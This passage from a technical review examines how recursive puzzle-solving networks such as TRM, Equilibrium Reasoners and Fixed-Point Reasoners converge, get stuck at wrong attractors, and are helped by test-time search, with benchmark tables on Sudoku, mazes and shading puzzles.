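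Viakhirev and colleagues got more direct evidence by changing the training objective to penalise how far the state moved in the last step of each training run. Without this penalty, their Sudoku network drifted instead of settling, and its accuracy on harder puzzles fell from 34% to 3%. Adding the penalty to a generic recurrent network for addition raised accuracy on longer carries from 12% to 88% and eliminated the loss of accuracy in long runs. Penalising changes in the answer but not in the state did not help. The Sudoku figures are not comparable with TRM's on Sudoku-Extreme, because most of the harder puzzles here had several valid solutions and any of them counted as correct.

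These networks also resembled the solved states in TRM. The successful networks could enlarge a disturbance about fivefold in one step, but disturbances shrank in the long run.

The classification gives each network a single label, but TRM's stability varies from puzzle to puzzle. A TRM that solves most of its test puzzles will look more settled, on average, than one that solves few, so part of the link between settling and accuracy may arise because solving puzzles makes a network look settled. This cannot explain the whole link, because one of the Sudoku networks settled strongly but solved nothing. A single label for TRM would also miss the late puzzles, which it solves in long runs even though its state is still expanding at step 16.

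On Huginn, the large looped language model, Viakhirev and colleagues found that none of the 2,585 tokens they measured settled, which contradicts Blayney and colleagues' conclusion. A small persistent orbit passes Blayney and colleagues' cosine test but fails Viakhirev and colleagues' test, which requires the movement to die away. This difference in criteria probably explains some of the disagreement, though the prompts differed too. Long runs reduced accuracy on some of the short test questions. On one addition task, accuracy fell from 69% after 8 loops to zero from 32 loops onwards, where the model gave every question the same wrong answer.

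### Unfinished or stuck

If TRM's state is still moving on a hard Sudoku at step 16, its current grid is almost certainly wrong, but you can't tell from the movement whether the network will find the right one. Late and persistent puzzles look much alike at that point. Growth along the direction of travel was somewhat higher for persistent puzzles, with a median of 3.44 against 2.28, but it was above 1 for 76% of late states and 88% of persistent ones, so a threshold of 1 would barely separate them. Krishna and colleagues could assign puzzles to the two groups only by running the network for another 496 steps, and the persistent puzzles are just those still unsolved by then.

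Some failed runs do almost stop changing. Shi and colleagues show a TRM run that approaches an incorrect, nearly fixed state, and adding a disturbance did not move it out of that state. On mazes, Krishna and colleagues found only 21 invalid paths among 1,000, and in those runs the reasoning state was typically changing by 0.2% per step. A stopping rule with a tolerance of 1% would accept these wrong paths as finished, while correctly treating most unsolved Sudoku runs as unfinished.

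A run that is still moving can be restarted instead of continued. One run of 512 steps uses as many steps as 32 runs of 16, and the maps of settling time suggest that a different start can be much faster. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) plots 50 runs of a model with built-in randomness on a single Sudoku, and some became trapped while others reached the solution. The gains from Sghaier and colleagues' noisy runs also favour restarting, but no one has compared restarting with continuing on the same puzzles with the same total number of steps.

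*Speed is Confidence* (2026) reports that running several TRM-type networks in parallel and taking the first answer to finish works much better than averaging their predictions. It also describes a single network, trained with four competing attempts per puzzle, that solved 96.9% of Sudoku-Extreme. Taking the first answer works only if runs rarely stop on wrong answers, which is true of TRM on Sudoku but may not be true on other tasks.

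## Reasoners built to converge, and the errors that remain

The state of the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) usually stops changing once the model has solved a Sudoku, although Jolicoeur-Martineau did not design it to settle. Three designs from 2026 are meant to settle, in the hope that the settled state will encode a correct answer. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues tested two of these designs on six kinds of puzzle, and one design scored far below an ordinary TRM on two of the six.

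### Random starts and noise in training

Huang and colleagues built Equilibrium Reasoners on TRM's network. Each training run starts from random noise, and each update adds a little more:

z → z + 0.95·(f(z, x) − z) + 0.01·ε,

where f is the learned update, x is the puzzle and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. The loss does not measure movement at all. It rewards right answers from many starts and under constant disturbance, which should make the correct states attract from a wide region.

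Training takes up to 16 steps on each puzzle. After each step it scores the answer, updates the weights, and carries the state forward, so the next step starts from a state that the network has actually reached. With a simpler version of the network, updating the weights after every step gave 74.7% on Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 47.1% when the losses were collected and the weights updated only at the end of the run.

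At test time the network can take more steps or run from many random starts. When it runs from many starts, Huang and colleagues keep the run with the smallest average residual over its last three steps. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. Maze-Unique is their own set of 30×30 mazes, each with only one shortest path.

| Steps | Starts | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|---|
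| 16 | 1 | 86.4 | 82.2 |
| 64 | 1 | 93.0 | 88.9 |
| 64 | 128 | 99.8 | 93.0 |

The 99.8% figure may be a little high. Huang and colleagues report 97.9% on a random sample of 2,048 of the same Sudoku puzzles, with the same number of steps and starts, and chance cannot explain a gap that large.

The residual determines which run is selected, but not when a run stops. A run stops after a fixed number of steps or when a learned halting score, like TRM's, turns positive. With a limit of 1,024 steps, stopping on this score cut the average run on the sample to 59 steps and lowered accuracy only from 96.1% to 95.3%.

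### Stopping when the state stops

Movahedi and colleagues, in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, let the residual decide when to stop. Their Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) is a looped transformer that normalises only the input to each sublayer. Such a state can grow without limit, so each sublayer shrinks the old state slightly before adding its update h:

z → α₁·z + β₁·h(z).

Between loops, the network mixes the problem x back into its state z by z → α₂·z + β₂·x. If one pass through the layers enlarges differences by at most a factor Λ, the whole loop is a contraction when α₂Λ is below 1. α₂ starts small but can change during training, so the trained network may not be a contraction.

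On some inputs the state did in fact circle around a fixed point without reaching it. FPRM therefore damps each step:

z → (1 − η)·z + η·f(z, x).

The averaging described at the start of this report is damping with η = 0.5. Damping turns an eigenvalue λ into 1 − η + ηλ. For λ = 0.5 + 1.5i, averaging gives an eigenvalue of size 1.06, which is still unstable, while η = 0.2 gives 0.95, which is stable. A small enough η stabilises any fixed point whose eigenvalues all have real parts below 1. FPRM reduces η whenever the residual has gone several steps without reaching a new low, and does not compute eigenvalues.

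FPRM stops when the largest change in any entry of the state, divided by the largest entry in the new state, falls below a tolerance. It measures this change before damping, so reducing η alone does not make the state look settled. In training, the network runs for a few loops, computes the loss on its answer, backpropagates through those loops only, and continues from the state it has reached.

FPRM, with 7 million parameters, solved 94.2% of Sudoku-Extreme and 87.0% of Maze-Hard, compared with 74.7% and 85.3% for the attention version of TRM. It also extrapolated on the permutation-tracking task described earlier. After training on lists of 32, it reached 98.8% accuracy on lists of 128, using more loops on longer lists.

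Movahedi and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.1, which is loose. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) reports that, with halting switched off, the released FPRM networks' accuracy on Sudoku was still rising after the average halting point. Some of that rise may come from puzzles that would normally have halted later, so it does not prove that FPRM stops too early on any given puzzle. The paper also tests its own maze network from eight starting states. All eight led to the same fixed point only when the weight on the injected problem was between about 0.6 and 0.8. The weight learned in training was 0.575.

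*Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) separates the existence of a fixed point from convergence to it. By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous step that maps a closed, bounded, convex region into itself has a fixed point there, whatever the weights. Repeating the step may still not converge to it, as in the earlier tanh example with a = 1.5.

### Starting from a proposed answer

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, in *Solve the Loop*, split the work between two networks. An ordinary transformer reads the problem and proposes an answer y₀, in the form of vectors that the readout can already decode. A second, usually smaller network R then refines it, and the output is the solution of

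y\* = R(y\*, y₀).

The proposal is both the starting state and the injected input. Without the injection, the refinement could settle at a point unrelated to the proposal. Anderson acceleration finds the solution and stops when the residual is small relative to the length of the state or it reaches an iteration limit. Training uses the one-term gradient approximation from equilibrium models.

During training, the proposal moves closer to the equilibrium. By the end, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad could remove the solver at test time with little loss of quality. The model then needs less compute to run, but the small loss also suggests that refinement was contributing little on those tasks by that point. In language modelling, a 770-million-parameter Attractor Model outperformed a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on twice as much text.

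The 27-million-parameter model's reported scores are 91.4% on Sudoku-Extreme and 93.1% on Maze-Hard. Movahedi and colleagues tried to reproduce the Sudoku result and got 71.4%. Shi and colleagues later found an indexing error in the released solver that made their training losses infinite or undefined. After correcting it, they trained three networks that averaged 94.8% on 3,072 puzzles, but they used a compute-intensive search at test time, so their figure does not confirm the 91.4%.

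### When a small residual implies a right answer

Huang and colleagues derive a condition under which a small residual guarantees a right answer. Suppose that z is near a fixed point z\*, and that the step contracts by a factor L in that region. The distance from z to z\* is then at most the residual divided by 1 − L. Suppose also that the readout at z\* is right, that every correct symbol leads its nearest rival by a score of at least γ, and that this lead changes by at most G per unit of distance. The answer at z is right if

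residual < (1 − L)·γ/G.

With L = 0.9, γ = 2 and G = 4, a residual below 0.05 guarantees a correct answer, provided the fixed point is correct. If the fixed point is wrong by a clear margin, the same calculation guarantees a wrong answer.

Whether small residuals go with right answers therefore depends on which fixed points training has created. Huang and colleagues plot accuracy against the average residual for runs of many lengths, and accuracy rises as the residual falls. This is weak evidence about individual puzzles, because longer runs could lower the average residual and solve more puzzles even if the puzzles whose residuals fell were not the ones newly solved. Comparing runs on the same puzzle is a better test. As described earlier, choosing the run with the smallest residual matched or beat a majority vote for models trained with random starts and noise, but could do worse than the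 vote for an ordinary TRM.

Huang and colleagues also warn that the link may not hold when a problem has several right answers. Most Maze-Hard mazes have more than one shortest path, but the training data gives only one, so training penalises the network for settling on any of the others. On these mazes, accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly with longer runs, so Huang and colleagues made Maze-Unique.

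Shi and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining TRM on the Maze-Hard mazes, with each given path replaced by a randomly chosen shortest path. Among answers that differed from the reference path, the share that kept changing rose from at most 6% to 53%, and accuracy fell to 53.1%. They also retrained it on Sudoku puzzles after removing clues until each puzzle had several solutions. Accuracy on ordinary Sudoku fell from 86.0% to 60.4%, but about 99% of the wrong answers still kept changing. Ambiguous training data therefore lowers accuracy but does not by itself make a network settle on wrong answers, because the rule that selects the training answer also matters.

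### What failed runs do

Shi and colleagues gave one trained TRM a budget averaging 6,400 steps per Sudoku, and it still failed on 4,320 of the 422,786 test puzzles. Several puzzles remained unsolved after more than 2.9 million steps. To find out what the state was doing in the failed runs, they applied a series of tests:

1. If the state changed by less than 2.5 millionths of its length per step for 16 steps in a row, they classed it as a near-fixed point.
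2. If it returned to the same place after some number of steps, up to 64, they classed it as periodic.
3. For the rest, they used the 0–1 test for chaos, along with an estimate of how fast neighbouring runs separate.

At each step, the 0–1 test computes one number from the state and moves a point in a plane by that amount, turning the direction of movement by a fixed angle each time. Regular motion of the state keeps the point within a bounded region, while chaotic motion makes it wander like a random walk. The test gives a value K near 0 for regular motion and near 1 for chaos. Shi and colleagues took the median over 100 turning angles. They called the motion irregular if K was at least 0.8 or if neighbouring runs separated by more than about 5% per step.

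The two measures do not always agree. On one Heyawake (cell-shading) puzzle, which the network solved correctly, K was 0.918 although neighbouring runs were slowly approaching each other. "Irregular" therefore describes a finite run and does not prove chaos.

Of the 4,320 Sudoku failures, 239 were near-fixed points, 4,073 were irregular, two were periodic and six were another kind or unresolved. One of the wrong near-fixed grids obeyed every row, column and box rule, but the network had overwritten a clue.

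These counts can be used to estimate how often a TRM's settled answers are wrong. If at least 90% of the puzzles it solved end at near-fixed points, fewer than one in a thousand of its settled Sudoku answers is wrong. A TRM trained on Maze-Hard settled on wrong answers in at least 42 of 1,000 mazes, so about 4% or more of its settled answers were wrong. Both estimates use a very strict tolerance, and a looser one would probably count more wrong answers as settled.

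The 239 stuck Sudoku runs are the best evidence that wrong attractors exist in TRM. The estimated spectral radius was below 1 for all of them, with a median of 0.92, although the estimate had stabilised for only 128. Shi and colleagues disturbed each stuck state in random directions, using seven sizes of disturbance and 16 trials at each size. The largest disturbance was equal to the length of the state vector. After 64 more steps, every run still gave its original wrong answer.

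However, adding noise to the usual starting state rescued substantially more of these puzzles. The rescue rate fell sharply when Shi and colleagues let the run take two steps before adding noise, so the random disturbances failed largely because they came too late. The stuck runs are also only 5.5% of the failures. In the irregular failed runs, even the largest disturbance produced a valid answer in only 0.13% of trials, so a run can be hard to rescue without being at a fixed point.

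### Changing the puzzle to change the step

Input-Conditioned Search, the method that Shi and colleagues propose, leaves the weights alone and changes the injected puzzle, and with it the step. On Sudoku the search works as follows:

1. Run TRM on the original puzzle.
2. If it finds no acceptable answer, pick blank cells where the network's two highest-scoring digits are nearly tied. Write in a digit other than its current answer, as though it were a clue, and run again from the usual start for 16 steps.
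3. Keep the most promising of these guesses, judged by whether the answer respects the guess and the clues and then by the halting score. Add further guesses to them.
4. If this fails, try up to 32 equivalent versions of the original puzzle, with relabelled digits or rearranged rows and columns.

The search accepts an answer when a checker confirms it or, if there is no checker, when the halting score is positive. The search resembles backtracking in conventional solvers, except that the network fills in the rest of the grid after each guess.

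Without a checker, TRM alone solved 87.85% of 49,152 puzzles in 20 steps. Adding only the equivalent versions raised this to 98.82%, adding only the guesses to 99.75%, and adding both to 99.81%. When the guesses were random, the full search scored 98.81%, no better than the equivalent versions alone. Random guesses reached 99.85% with a checker, so they do lead the network to right answers, but without a checker the search more often accepts a wrong one.

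### A proof that a wrong attractor can vanish

Shi and colleagues proved that changing the input can remove a wrong attractor from a trained network. They used six small networks trained on 4×4 Sudoku, with states of 256 or 512 numbers. Let e₀ be the vectors that encode the original puzzle, and e₁ those for the puzzle with a guess written in. They blended the two,

e(λ) = (1 − λ)·e₀ + λ·e₁,

and followed a wrong fixed point as λ rose from 0. In some cases it met an unstable fixed point and both vanished, in a fold like the one in the step y → d + y⁵.

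Because of rounding errors, an ordinary computation can only suggest such a fold, so the proof uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain its true value. The computer checks that a correction similar to Newton's method is a contraction on a small box around the candidate fold and maps the box into itself. By Banach's theorem, the box then contains exactly one solution of the equations for a fold. Further checks establish that one eigenvalue is exactly +1 and the others lie inside the unit circle, that the pair of fixed points vanishes on one side of the fold, and that the readout is wrong throughout the box.

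Tests of 376 combinations of network, puzzle and guess turned up 57 folds, and the proof was completed for 51 of them. The guess was the correct digit in 42 of the 51. When the network was restarted from its old wrong state with λ just past the fold, 31 of the 42 runs with a correct guess ended at the right answer, as did one of the nine with an incorrect guess.

The proof covers only the neighbourhood of each fold. A blend of two encodings is not a real puzzle, and another wrong attractor may be present once the guess is fully written in, at λ = 1. On one 9×9 Sudoku, numerical tracking, without a proof, showed the wrong fixed point disappearing at a fold, but the same branch of solutions turned back and reached λ = 1 as a stable wrong answer.

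In the full-size network, writing in a guess usually does not seem to remove the wrong attractor. Shi and colleagues wrote in 16 guesses for each of the 239 stuck puzzles. When the runs continued from the stuck state, none solved the puzzle, and 98.3% ended at a near-fixed state with the same wrong answer. When the runs restarted from the usual initial state, 73.9% of those with a correct guess succeeded, compared with 10.1% of those with an incorrect one. So after most correct guesses, the changed step had both a right attractor and a wrong one, and the starting state determined which one the run reached.

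The change to the input need not last, either. Fresh runs on equivalent versions of the stuck puzzles reached the right answer 35.4% of the time. Runs that took only one step on the changed version before returning to the original puzzle did so 34.6% of the time. On these puzzles, changing the input evidently helps mainly by sending the run in a different direction at the start. On mazes, keeping the changed version helped more, raising the success rate from 60.5% to 72.4%.

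### Six kinds of puzzle

The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, averaged over three trained networks, first with an answer checker and then without one. In Light-Up the solver places lamps, and in Nurikabe, Tapa and Heyawake it shades cells. GRAM, from *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, has built-in randomness. The attractor model ran on only 3,072 of the Sudoku puzzles.

| Method | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | Light-Up | Nurikabe | Tapa | Heyawake |
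|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, standard run | 86.0 / 86.0 | 91.6 / 91.6 | 99.7 / 99.7 | 83.8 / 83.8 | 72.8 / 72.8 | 86.4 / 86.4 |
| TRM, 6,400 steps | 98.2 / 98.1 | 91.6 / 85.1 | 100 / 99.7 | 84.9 / 80.9 | 75.4 / 67.7 | 87.8 / 84.3 |
| TRM, many noisy runs | 98.3 / 98.3 | 92.4 / 91.8 | 100 / 100 | 86.1 / 84.9 | 76.4 / 74.9 | 88.7 / 88.7 |
| GRAM | 97.5 / 97.2 | 90.8 / 84.7 | 99.7 / 99.1 | 91.9 / 86.1 | 52.3 / 43.1 | 97.1 / 93.6 |
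| Equilibrium Reasoner | 98.8 / 98.8 | 95.0 / 87.4 | 91.4 / 80.2 | 77.1 / 57.7 | 26.7 / 17.4 | 31.6 / 18.8 |
| Attractor Model | 94.8 / 94.8 | 80.7 / 53.6 | 100 / 100 | 89.0 / 87.6 | 82.2 / 78.1 | 94.2 / 92.2 |
| Input-Conditioned Search | 99.94 / 99.70 | 100 / 99.1 | 100 / 100 | 95.9 / 88.4 | 95.9 / 86.7 | 99.1 / 94.5 |

The search's advantage over longer and noisier TRM runs is the most secure result here. All of these methods used the same trained weights, so differences in training cannot explain it. On Tapa with a checker, running TRM for 6,400 steps raised its score by less than 3 points and adding noise raised it by less than 4, while the search raised it by 23. Across the six tasks, the search also used roughly 10 to 525 times less computation than the other test-time methods.

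For Equilibrium Reasoners, the two figures in each cell also show how well the network selects among its own candidate answers. The figure with a checker counts a puzzle as solved if any candidate is right, while the figure without one counts only the candidate the method selects, normally the one with the smallest residual. Selecting this way loses nothing on Sudoku. When a right answer was among the candidates, the method returned one for about 92% of puzzles on Maze-Hard, 75% on Nurikabe and only 60% on Heyawake. Huang and colleagues had cautioned that the residual is a learned proxy whose reliability depends on the attractors, and it is a poor proxy on these tasks.

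Selection explains only part of the low scores on Tapa and Heyawake. Even with a checker, Equilibrium Reasoners solved 26.7% of the Tapa puzzles, compared with 72.8% for a single standard TRM run. That gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only 65 test puzzles. For most puzzles, the network could not reach a right answer from its random starts.

Designing for convergence is probably not the cause. Attractor Models are built to converge in a more literal sense than Equilibrium Reasoners are, and they beat the standard TRM run on Nurikabe, Tapa and Heyawake, with and without a checker. But they did worse than TRM on Maze-Hard, so convergence does not guarantee success.

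Poor tuning is a more plausible explanation. Shi and colleagues trained Equilibrium Reasoners with the officially released code and came within a point of the published score on Sudoku, so the code evidently works on the task it was written for. Huang and colleagues chose their noise and damping settings using Sudoku and deliberately used a small network for mazes, with 128 numbers per cell instead of 512. If any of these settings were reused for the new puzzles, the scores could be low for reasons unrelated to attractors.

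Random starts and noise may also be the problem. They require the network to solve each puzzle from any state, which may be too much to learn from a small training set. Scores on the training puzzles would help separate these explanations, since a network that fails even on these has not learned the task. A direct test would train TRM on Tapa with random starts alone, with noise alone and with both, at the same network size and over a range of noise levels.
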